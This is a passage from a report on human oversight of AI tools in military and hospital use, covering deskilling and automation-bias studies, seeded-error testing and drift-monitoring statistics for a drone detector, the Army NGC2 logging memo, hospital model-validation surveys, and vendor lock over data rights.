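Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no deskilling in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers compared the share of colonoscopies in each period in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

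| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the doctors performed no better or worse after losing the AI than before they had it.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Most of the doctors used AI for only about 100 colonoscopies, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer after it was removed. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the air base would have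 to take its own measurements. It could have operators work some recorded shifts with the detector switched off, and track how many drones they find from one year to the next.

### Explanations, handlers and limits on use

Researchers disagree about what operators need to know about opaque systems such as learned models. Supporters of explainable AI want the system to show the reasons for its output, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led it to report a drone. Lindelauf and Meerveld put this view in the title of their 2025 War on the Rocks article, *Building trust in military AI starts with opening the black box*.

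Explanations of a model's advice are meant to help people catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding a heat map of the X-ray regions behind the advice reduced that drop only to 9.1 points.

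The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to seven points. The experiment tested one kind of explanation on people who had no practice with it, so a better kind might help more. Gaube and colleagues, citing several other studies, warn that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that familiarity matters more than transparency. A dog handler cannot know what the dog is thinking but learns from long experience with it when it is likely to misbehave. Wood proposes that future operators of military AI start working with the system while developers are still training it. They would study the data, see what mistakes the system makes and how developers correct them, and try to trick or break it themselves. Later they would help with troubleshooting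 and have a say in retraining.

Wood also notes limits to the comparison with dogs. A networked AI can spread one mistake across many machines, and it fails because of bad data or jamming, not fear. He adds that soldiers should not become so attached to a machine that they risk their lives for it, citing a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

Wood's case rests on argument, and the experiments bear on it only indirectly. They suggest that everyday familiarity with a system is not enough. In the mammography experiment, the first ten suggestions readers saw from the system were all correct, which could only teach them to trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Both findings favour the part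 of Wood's proposal in which handlers try to break the system, because they would then see it fail.

The full proposal would be hard for the air base to carry out because its detector, unlike a dog, changes about 12 times during a 24-month posting. Handlers would have to either join the vendor's engineers for every retraining or learn each version's weaknesses afterwards from recorded cases.

A more cautious answer is to limit the system's use to what its users understand. Wood and Rebera (2026) take this view in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which builds on the handler idea. By default, they would leave an opaque system switched off if people or a more predictable system can do the job. They argue that a commander who only partly understands the system should restrict where and when it operates, and that one who lacks a minimum of understanding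 should not use it.

They also treat judgement as a limited supply that fatigue and overload use up. Commanders should hand tasks to an opaque system only when they would otherwise run out of judgement for decisions that matter more.

This rule depends on people knowing how much they understand. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a limited AI background relied on AI most, and they may be the least able to tell what they don't know. Wood and Rebera would let superiors take the decision away from unsuitable subordinates, but superiors need evidence of who is unsuitable.

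They also expect sparing use to protect operators' skills. But the Polish doctors worked both with and without AI, so if AI did cause their detection rate to fall, working without it some of the time did not protect them.

An organisation can count how often a handler is right, even if Wood and Rebera are right that good judgement, such as how the handler senses trouble, cannot be fully quantified. It could compare three groups of operators: one given explanations, one given practice at breaking the system, and one given only the ordinary course. All three would need to face the same known errors.

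### Running a seeded-error test

The air base could run a seeded-error test, in which testers insert known errors into a system's outputs and count how many the operators catch.

1. The commander sets the standard in advance. Here it is that operators catch 80 per cent of errors. The commander also sets a limit on how many correct outputs they may wrongly challenge.
2. The test team collects recordings in which it knows what really happened. It can use the base's confirmed drone flights and add recordings of birds and friendly aircraft. The team replays the raw sensor data through the current version of the detector, because saved outputs would test what operators know about an old one.
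3. The team creates two kinds of error. Deleting the alert for a real drone tests whether operators fail to act when the system is silent. Adding an alert for a gull tests whether they act on wrong information. Errors that the detector has really made are better than imaginary ones.
4. Someone outside the team checks that the cameras, radar or flight schedule reveal each error. When Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias, they left out the rounds in which participants could not have verified the advice.
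5. The team mixes the errors with ordinary cases, for example 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The share matters because operators who expect many errors may look harder than they do on a normal shift. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, designed a study around a similar concern, using a set of mammograms in which half came from women with cancer.
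6. Operators first write down the conditions in which they expect the detector to fail. They then work through the cases, flag any output they think is wrong and say what they would do about it. Ten operators with 100 cases each would need about 50 minutes at 30 seconds a case.
7. The team scores predictions, detections and actions separately, and counts the correct outputs that operators challenged. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors, used similar rules. It scored the reading of a breast image separately from the recommended treatment, and counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

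The test is safest on a separate console with no connection to the alarm, but operators will know they are in a test, so they will probably catch more errors than they would at work. A test during a real shift is more realistic but more dangerous.

Airport security tests screeners with software known as Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. After responding, the screener sees a message that the weapon image was inserted.

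If the base tests operators on live shifts, it should only add false alerts. It should use the separate console for tests that hide the alert for a real drone. During live tests, a second operator should watch the unaltered feed and have the authority to raise the alarm. The software should tag each false alert and block it from reaching the alarm, other bases or any weapon. The person running the test should tell the operator that an alert was false as soon as the operator responds, and stop the test if a real drone appears.

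The team then has to remove the false alerts from the base's logs and from any data it sends to the vendor. Otherwise an auditor might count them as faults, or the vendor might retrain the model on them as if the drones had been real.

### What 35 catches out of 50 can show

Suppose that the operators catch 35 of the 50 seeded errors, or 70 per cent. With a different 50 errors they might have caught 32 or 38, so the base needs a range as well as a single figure. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives:

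Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors caught (0.70), n is the number of errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is 0.686 ± 0.123, or about 56 to 81 per cent. If the base repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals it calculated would contain the operators' true catch rate.

The test would show that operators meet the 80 per cent standard only if the whole interval lay above 80, and almost all of it lies below. The test doesn't quite prove that they fall short either, because operators with a true rate of exactly 80 per cent would catch 35 or fewer errors in about 6 per cent of such tests. The best estimate of the monitoring gap is 10 percentage points, but it could be anywhere from zero to 24.

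With 50 errors, operators would have to catch at least 46 to show that they meet the standard. Catching 45, or 90 per cent, would not be enough, because the lower end of the interval would be 79 per cent.

Operators who are only slightly better than the standard need a much longer test. If their true rate is 85 per cent, the base would need about 470 errors for a four-in-five chance of showing that they exceed 80 per cent. At 50 errors per 1,000 cases, that means 9,400 cases, or about two and a half hours for each of the 31 operators who are qualified and current.

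The number of errors caught also doesn't show whether operators responded to them correctly. If operators chose the right response to 30 of the 35 errors they caught, they dealt correctly with only 60 per cent of all the errors. If they also challenged 95 of the 950 correct outputs, 35 of their 130 challenges were right. A commander who saw those figures might hesitate to let operators overrule the detector without a second opinion.

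These calculations treat the 50 errors as independent, but ten operators saw five each, and some operators are better than others. If results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 errors give about as much information as 28 independent ones. The interval then widens to about 51 to 84 per cent.

Five errors are also too few to judge one person. An operator who catches all five has a confidence interval of 57 to 100 per cent for their detection rate, so the base can use this test to assess its training but not to certify individual operators.

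## Monitoring the system in daily use

On an ordinary shift at the air base, nobody knows the right answers in advance the way testers do in a seeded-error test. The detector may be getting worse even if the operators are as good as ever. To monitor it, the base has to record what the detector did, find out what really happened, and check whether the two disagree more often over time.

### How a system drifts

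Drift can start with a change in the inputs. Snow on the tarmac or dirt on a lens gives the detector images unlike those in its training data, so it may miss drones it would otherwise have caught. The correct label for an input can also change. If intruders begin to fly drones shaped like gulls, an image that used to indicate a bird will sometimes indicate a drone, even when the lens is clean.

If the types of drone that are harder to recognise become more common, the overall detection rate can fall even though the detector is no worse at recognising any type. The base should therefore keep a separate count for each type.

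*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a case of drift at the University of Michigan's hospital. The hospital used a model built by Epic, an electronic health records company, to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Covid-19 patients arrived in 2020, fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as reliably as it had before, and the Epic Sepsis Model gave too many false alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI switched it off in April. Inspecting the software would have revealed no fault, because only the patients had changed.

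Some signs of drift appear before anyone knows whether the detector was right. The base can watch the number of alerts each day, the detector's average confidence, and the share of alerts that operators overrule. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it may be harmless. For example, a spring migration of geese could double the alerts without affecting how many drones the detector finds. These measures can also stay steady while detection gets worse, because a drone that the detector misses produces no alert, confidence score or operator decision.

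### From recording a case to stopping the system

The first step is to record the sensor data, the detector's output, the model version and the operator's action for each case. Without the version, a year's average would mix the results of about six models. The operator's action is needed to tell later whether the detector missed a drone or the operator dismissed a correct alert.

The record should also show whether the inputs arrived intact. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoW OIG, 2026) recommended that the department's chief digital and AI office introduce validation checks on its data systems and automatically notify the systems' owners when a connection between systems produces errors. If a sensor feed at the air base fails without such a warning, an operator could take the lack of detections to mean that nothing is in the air.

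Next, the base has to establish what happened, using evidence that does not come from the detector, such as cameras, radar and sentries. If staff review only the flights that the detector flagged, they will calculate a detection rate of 100 per cent, because they never look for the ones it missed. They also need to check a sample of periods without alerts, or fly the base's own drones at recorded times and see whether the detector reacts. Establishing what happened can take much longer in medicine, where a clinic may not learn for a year or more that a scan it passed as clear contained a cancer.

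The third step is to compare the results with a baseline. The base would do better to use its own results from the local retest of the current version than the vendor's advertised detection rate, which was measured elsewhere and perhaps on drones that were easier to detect. It would also do well to set a new baseline after each update.

The fourth step is to choose an alarm threshold, the number of misses that triggers an investigation or a switch to other methods. A lower threshold catches a real decline sooner but produces more false alarms. Finally, the base has to name the person on each shift who may stop relying on the detector, and make sure sentries and radar can take over.

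All five steps get harder if the logs are on the vendor's servers, or if the base has the logs but nobody there can read them.

| Step | The vendor keeps the logs | Nobody on site can read the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Record each case | The base sees only the records that the vendor chooses or has agreed to release | Nobody notices that a field, such as the model version, is missing |
| Establish the true outcome | Camera footage is at the base and the alerts are elsewhere, so staff cannot match them | Staff can confirm a flight but cannot find the alert that belongs to it |
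| Compare with a baseline | The vendor picks the period and the cases for the comparison | The base falls back on the vendor's advertised rate |
| Set an alarm threshold | The vendor sees the decline first and has a commercial reason to play it down | The alarm is one more message that staff do not understand |
| Stop the system | The shift commander has to wait for the vendor's account | The shift commander has to act on a hunch |

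A base without the vendor's logs can still measure the detection rate. For each confirmed flight, an operator could record on a paper form the time, the type of drone, whether an alert appeared, which version was running and what the operator did. Finding out why the detector missed a drone would still require the sensor data and the full log.

### The Army memo on NGC2

In 2025 the US Army found that it could not carry out even the first step on one of its most important software projects. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so they can share data and make decisions faster. That year the defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

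In an internal memo about the prototype signed on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote that "we cannot see what users are doing". The system kept no log of users' actions, and any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance. Breaking Defense published the story first, and Stone (2025) reported it for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

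The Army had not assessed the security of some third-party applications on the platform. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had over 200 still to be assessed. Chiulli concluded that an intruder could probably gain lasting access undetected, and that the Army should treat the platform as a very high risk. He also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

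Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the company had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters in early October that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. The Army held a planned exercise on 15 September without delay, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

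The Army plausibly fixed most of the weaknesses quickly, since the memo described an early prototype and the review was meant to find faults. But Palantir answered only for its own software, and the replies in these reports do not cover when the Army became able to see what users did or who would hold the records. A software patch also cannot recover missing logs, so if a soldier had misused classified data in August, the Army might never have learned about it, even if it closed the loophole in September.

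By the summer of 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters that they scanned each application's code both before and after it went into use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour by an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised.

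This is a clear improvement on the situation that Chiulli described, although the evidence comes from officials during a press visit. They were describing security monitoring, which would not detect wrong answers from a healthy, uncompromised application. Some soldiers at the same exercise temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

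About 10,000 soldiers took part in that exercise in the Mojave Desert in July. Some told reporters that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and certain applications did not show them all the data they needed. The division commander's verdict gave DefenseScoop's *Ready, but not done* (2026) its title. Officials called the exercise a success but said that some of the weaker components might go no further.

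In December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half of the programme's development funds until the Army had shown that it worked (The Washington Times, 2025), but the programme has kept growing. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer, the shared source of data for all the applications, with Palantir and Raft as partners (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Anduril then won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The first stage, which costs $162.8 million, extends the data layer to I Corps, which covers the Pacific (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026).

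Ceder (2026) reports in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* that the corps's commander hopes to have the system in place by the end of September 2027 but said in October that this depended on resources he did not control.

The Army's longer-term aim is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had no detailed schedule for doing so and no lifetime cost estimate for the whole effort. Army evaluators had reported good progress after an exercise early in the year, but they planned to review the system's vulnerabilities in later tests. Without a lifetime estimate, the Army is unlikely to have worked out the cost of monitoring the system at every headquarters.

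### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

Hospitals are often better placed to monitor a vendor's model because they hold both its outputs and the patient records that show what happened. For example, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with patient outcomes for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in about 7 per cent of those stays.

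At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

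The study covered a single hospital system, and Epic has since revised the model. Ross (2022) reported in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that the company had changed how it defined the onset of sepsis and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The 2021 results therefore should not count against the current version, but they still illustrate a problem that customers could find only by checking for themselves.

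*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025), which uses a 2023 national survey, found that 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had tested their models for accuracy on data from their own health system and 44 per cent had tested them for bias, according to a passage quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*.

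The newest federal figures look better. By 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records, according to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office. Its analysis separates hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models from those that had evaluated only some:

| Type of evaluation | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 | Did not know, 2024 |
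|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Nong and colleagues report 61 per cent and ASTP reports 80 per cent for the same year, probably because they counted differently. Nong and colleagues' figures almost match the federal ones for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, a study of the 2024 survey, uses the same strict definition. The widely repeated finding that 56 per cent of hospitals did not test for bias is less alarming under this definition, because many of those hospitals had tested some of their models. The strict count is still more useful for safety, since a hospital that has tested three models out of ten has no test results for the other seven.

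Larger and richer hospitals do more testing. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues found local testing more likely at hospitals with higher profit margins and at members of larger health systems. ASTP found more testing at medium and large hospitals, and less at rural ones and at the small, remote hospitals that the US government classes as "critical access". Rural and critical-access hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI at all. So are independent hospitals, 37 per cent of which used it in 2024, compared with 86 per cent of hospitals in larger systems.

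About 80 per cent of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from the developer of their electronic records, and half had built some of their own. Those that built their own were more likely to test them, according to MedTech Dive. Buying a model may not itself lead to less testing, since a hospital that can build one already employs people who can test it and probably has more money.

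ASTP also found that hospitals using the market-leading records vendor were more likely than others to test locally, which suggests that vendor dependence does not always go with poor monitoring. These hospitals may be larger, or the vendor may make testing easier.

The surveys probably overstate how well hospitals evaluate their AI models. Only 51 per cent of hospitals responded in 2024, and although ASTP adjusted for size and ownership, it could not adjust for how interested each hospital was in AI. The respondents, typically chief information officers, were describing their own institutions. They could answer yes if anyone had tested the model on data from the wider health system, so a rural hospital might have relied on a test that used data from patients in a city. The survey set no standard for the tests, and the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive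 AI Gap* (2025) acknowledges that evaluations vary in depth.

The figures also leave out generative AI, which has become more common than predictive AI in American hospitals, judging by the title of *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Two-thirds named a special committee and 41 per cent named IT staff. Sharing the work can bring in more expertise, but a hospital still needs one person or committee with the power to switch a model off, as Michigan's did in 2020.

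### How long the air base needs to notice a fall

Suppose that the air base's detector normally catches 95 per cent of drones and that drift lowers this to 85 per cent. The base needs to see enough flights to tell a real decline from a run of bad luck. A standard formula gives the number:

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the normal detection rate (0.95) and p₁ is the lower one (0.85). The base accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm (z₁ = 1.645) and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing the fall (z₂ = 0.842). It therefore needs about 44 confirmed flights, which takes just over two weeks at 20 flights a week.

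However, confirming a flight takes time, and a base with few staff might confirm only five a week. At that rate it would need about 62 days to reach a conclusion about the model, but the vendor replaces the model every 60. The base would have checked about 43 flights when the new version arrived, and would have to start again.

| Detection rate falls from 95% to | Confirmed flights needed | Time at 20 a week | Time at 10 a week | Time at 5 a week |
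|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 53 days | 105 days | 210 days |
| 85% | 44 | 15 days | 31 days | 62 days |
| 80% | 22 | 8 days | 15 days | 31 days |

Small declines are the hardest to notice. Even a base that confirms every flight needs 53 of the 60 days a version is in use to detect a drop to 90 per cent, and it will probably miss the drop if it starts halfway through that period.

Drones continue to get past the detector while the base collects its evidence. If the detection rate falls to 85 per cent and the base checks all 20 flights a week, the detector will miss about four more drones than usual before the base has enough data. If the base checks only five of the 20, about 176 drones will have flown by then, and the detector will have missed roughly 18 more than usual.

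The base would turn the formula into a simple rule, such as investigating after five misses in 44 flights. That rule has an 81 per cent chance of detecting the fall and about a 7 per cent chance of a false alarm, slightly more than intended because misses come in whole numbers. To meet both targets, the base would have to wait for 52 flights and investigate after six misses. Either rule would cause one or two false alarms a year at a base that checks every flight, even if the detector never got worse.

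The base switches to sentries and radar if the detector misses three drones in a week of 20 flights. This rule would catch a sudden collapse within days. But a detector that still caught 95 per cent of drones would trigger the switch about four times a year, and one that had fallen to 85 per cent would not trigger it in two weeks out of five. The base needs this rule for emergencies and the other rule for slow decline.

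The base could also keep a running score, a method known as CUSUM, instead of waiting for each batch of 44 to finish. Every miss adds 1.10 points and every detection subtracts 0.11, but the score never drops below zero. These values come from dividing the probability of each result at a detection rate of 85 per cent by its probability at 95 per cent, then taking the natural logarithm. Ten detections roughly cancel one miss, so the score stays low while the detector works normally and climbs when misses cluster. CUSUM works better than the batch test when a decline starts partway through a batch. The base would set the alarm level by simulating how often a detector working normally would reach it.

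All these figures are approximate because they were calculated as if the base knew its normal detection rate exactly and one miss did not make another more likely. A retest on a small number of flights leaves the baseline uncertain, and an intruder who has found a blind spot may return every night.

The vendor's logs would not solve the problem under the present contract. The base receives 60 records a year, so even if each covered a different confirmed flight, it would need almost nine months to collect 44. The vendor would have replaced the model four times by then.

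Bases that use the same version could pool their results. Four bases that each confirm five flights a week would together confirm 44 in just over two weeks. Pooling would reveal a fault in the version but could hide drift at one site, because good results from three detectors would outweigh poor results from one with snow on its lens.

To detect problems specific to its own site, the base has to confirm more flights. If the commander wants to know within 30 days that detection has fallen to 85 per cent, the base needs to confirm a little over ten flights a week. If it confirms only five, its monitoring gap is just over five a week. The base could close that gap by flying its own drones past the detector six times a week, provided they resemble the drones intruders use.

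## Repairing faults when the vendor holds the data and skills

When the air base learns that its detector is missing more drones, its technicians can clean a lens or replace a cable, but they depend on the vendor to correct the model. The US military has similarly depended on the makers of its conventional weapons for decades, and its experience shows how this dependence develops.

### How vendor lock arises

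It usually starts with who paid for development. Under US defence law, as GAO explains, the government gets unlimited rights to technical data that it alone paid to develop, and narrower rights to whatever a company developed with its own money. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, names five categories:

| Category | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
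|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use the data for any purpose and share it with anyone |
| Government purpose rights | Both sides paid | Share the data with other companies for government work; the rights become unlimited after five years |
| Limited rights | The company paid, for technical data | Use the data internally, with few exceptions |
| Restricted rights | The company paid, for software | Run the software, but with tight limits on copying and sharing |
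| Specially negotiated rights | The two sides agree on their own terms | Whatever the agreement allows |

Whoever paid to develop an item, the government has unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training. But the law excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data", meaning the steps a manufacturer follows to make the item. Defence officials told GAO that repairs often require this data, so programmes and contractors argue about which rule applies.

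A right to data is of little use until the customer has the data, so the contract has to list each item and specify how detailed it should be. At the lowest level of detail, the customer may get little more than sketches. A full "product" package would let another competent manufacturer make the same part without help from the original designer.

The Pentagon used to prefer that contractors maintain its weapons, so many programmes ordered little maintenance data. The military may not want to do the work itself until years later, and once production ends, it has hardly any bargaining power. According to CSIS, the manufacturer of an Army helicopter asked $990 million for the data needed to maintain its rotor blades, and another contractor quoted $2 billion for data on an Army drone. Even if the Army had paid, it would still have needed technicians who knew how to use the data.

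### The audit of five weapon systems

In its September 2025 audit, GAO examined how five US weapon programmes handled data rights. All five had vendor lock.

| Programme | Dependence on a vendor | Effect on repairs | What the programme did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 fighter | Only one company can make certain radio-frequency cables | Maintainers take cables from grounded aircraft | Bought a full data package with the last batch of aircraft, on negotiated terms |
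| F-35 fighter | Maintainers lack the data to repair significant corrosion | They have to wait for contractors, who are too few | Is buying technical data in stages |
| Littoral Combat Ship | Manufacturers hold the data, spare parts and special tools for systems such as the engines | Manufacturers repair ships in the order the requests arrive | Made contracts directly with the manufacturers of some parts |
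| Stryker armoured vehicle | The Army could not buy unlimited rights to the base vehicle | The Army pays the manufacturer about $534 million over five years for technical support | Favoured bidders who offered more data rights when it bought a new gun version |
| Virginia-class submarine | Companies own the data for certain components | The companies' schedules determine when repairs happen, and maintainers sometimes take parts from other submarines | Planned to stock parts that take a long time to obtain |

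The F/A-18 programme had been trying to buy the data for its cables for more than a decade. It considered copying or stockpiling the part, but decided both would cost too much.

On one Littoral Combat Ship, a qualified repair firm was ready to replace a broken crane motor but would not finish the job unless the manufacturer was present. The Navy waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials called quick. The Navy also could not move the manufacturer from one ship to a more urgent one.

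The F-35 programme struggles partly because its data goes out of date. The contractor delivers fixed copies, which are often outdated, so the programme pays for access to the contractor's own systems. GAO recommended in 2014 that the programme write an intellectual property strategy, and the programme released one in July 2025. The House Armed Services Committee has since asked for a list of the critical F-35 data rights and the cost of buying them, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Approves $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA With ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

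Programmes also struggled to check the data they did receive. Two people on the F/A-18 programme sampled 5 per cent of the documents in each delivery and sent the whole delivery back if they found an error. Officials said they rejected 80 per cent of deliveries because the contractor had marked documents improperly. The share of documents with errors could have been much lower. If 3 per cent of the documents in a delivery of 1,000 had errors, reviewers checking 50 would have a nearly 80 per cent chance of finding at least one.

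The markings matter because they show what maintainers may share and with whom. Correcting them sometimes took months or years. The Stryker programme received at least 1,274 items under one contract, and its officials were not sure that anyone had reviewed them all.

The audit also cites a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes, published in November 2022. For half of the programmes that responded, missing data or rights made it harder to do their own maintenance or seek competing bids. Most said they could not overcome the barriers to getting what they needed, and nearly half said the price a company asked was not fair and reasonable.

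The survey is a better guide than the audit to how common the problem is. GAO chose programmes with data-rights problems that it or others had already reported, so finding vendor lock in all five is weak evidence about other programmes. The audit relies heavily on interviews with officials and maintainers, and it doesn't compare repair times with and without data rights. Most of its examples involve conventional equipment, such as cables, engines and corroded metal.

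The Pentagon agreed with the audit's three recommendations, which were to give older programmes better guidance, assess tools for checking data, and share lessons between programmes. All three were still open in September 2026, when GAO also found that Congress had not clarified the rule on manufacturing data. The Pentagon expects to publish its revised guidebook in July 2027.

Schwartz, Dawoodani and Di Stasio (2026), in *Neglect With the Old, In With the New*, doubt that data rights are a main cause of the US military's maintenance problems. They reviewed official reports and statements and found that most did not mention IP. They instead blame shortages of maintainers and spare parts, underfunded maintenance and ageing equipment. Schwartz is a senior fellow at the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body that opposes the proposed law on repair rights, and the GAO reports the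 paper cites do not include the audit of data rights. But the point about staff is hard to dismiss, because nobody at the air base could retrain the vendor's model even if the vendor handed it over.

### What a customer needs to repair a model

A mechanic needs a drawing, a spare part and tools. The list for a learned model is different:

| Item | Why a repair needs it | Who has it at the air base |
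|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters, or weights, or else a way to retrain it on the vendor's servers | Without either, the base would have to train a new model from scratch | Vendor |
| Training data | A model retrained only on new examples can get worse at what it did before | Vendor |
| Test data | It shows whether the correction has caused other errors | Vendor, though the base has recordings of its own confirmed flights |
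| Configuration | The same model behaves differently with another alert threshold or image setting | Vendor, though the base can see some settings |
| Logs | They show which cases went wrong and when the problem began | Vendor, which releases 60 records a year |
| Tools | Engineers need software to label data, train the model and install the result, and computers powerful enough to run it | Vendor |
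| Skilled staff | Someone has to find the cause and judge whether the correction is good enough | Vendor, though the base's technicians can repair the hardware |

If one item is missing, the others can be much less useful. An engineer who has the weights and training data but no record of the configuration might retrain a good model when the fault was an alert threshold set too high.

The US categories of data rights do not fit these items well. If the vendor develops a detector with its own money and improves it with the base's recordings, the vendor and the government can each claim to have paid for part of it. The vendor could also argue that its training data and training code are process data, because it uses them to make the model. The government's automatic rights to maintenance data would then not cover them, even though retraining is the maintenance the model needs. If the model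 runs only on the vendor's servers, the contract may not require the vendor to deliver it.

The base could get a model repaired without having its own copy of everything if its contract let it send labelled recordings to the vendor and order a retrained model within a fixed number of days. The House's 2025 defence bill included a similar arrangement, which would have let the government pay for technical data or software each time it used them. This kind of contract protects the vendor's secrets and saves the base from hiring engineers it would rarely need, but the base still cannot repair the model if the vendor is unavailable.

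Letting the base adjust the alert threshold would be even easier. Lowering it makes the detector report less certain detections, so operators get more false alarms but miss fewer drones. The base could make that change in minutes and use it as a stopgap while the vendor works on a proper repair.

### One fault from diagnosis to redeployment

Suppose that the detector starts to miss a new type of small drone. The repair might go as follows:

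| Step | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the fault | Staff compare confirmed flights with alerts and see that most of the misses involve the same type of drone | Base |
| 2. Protect the base | The commander switches to sentries and radar | Base |
| 3. Check the hardware | A technician inspects the lenses, cables and power supply | Base or the vendor's technician on site |
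| 4. Reproduce the fault | Someone replays the recordings through the current version and earlier ones | Base for the current version; vendor for any version the base has not kept |
| 5. Find the cause | An engineer examines the configuration, the software and the model | **Vendor only** |
| 6. Collect examples | Staff record flights of the new drone and label them | Base, in a format the vendor can use |
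| 7. Retrain the model | An engineer adds the examples to the training data and produces a new version | **Vendor only** |
| 8. Test the new version | Testers check old and new types of drone | Vendor on its own test data; base on local cases |
| 9. Redeploy | The vendor packages the new version and sends it to the base | **Vendor only** |
| 10. Confirm the repair | Staff check whether the detector now finds the new drone | Base |

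The vendor alone handles only three of the ten steps, but the base cannot finish the repair without those three. The vendor also depends on the base, because it may not learn about the missed drones until the base sends its recordings.

A vendor technician on site can speed up the early steps by ruling out a hardware fault and describing the problem clearly to the engineers. But the technician usually can't retrain the model, so adding technicians at the base would not speed up retraining. How long retraining takes depends on how many engineers the vendor has and which customer they help first, much as the Navy's ships had to wait their turn for the manufacturer.

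### The dispute over a military right to repair

The US military wants more power to repair its own equipment, and Congress has debated this in its annual defence authorisation acts. In 2025 both chambers passed versions of the fiscal year 2026 act that included a right to repair. According to CSIS, the Senate version would have made contractors supply maintenance instructions modelled on those required for aircraft, while the House version would have given the military "fair and reasonable access" to the parts, tools and information it needed for repairs.

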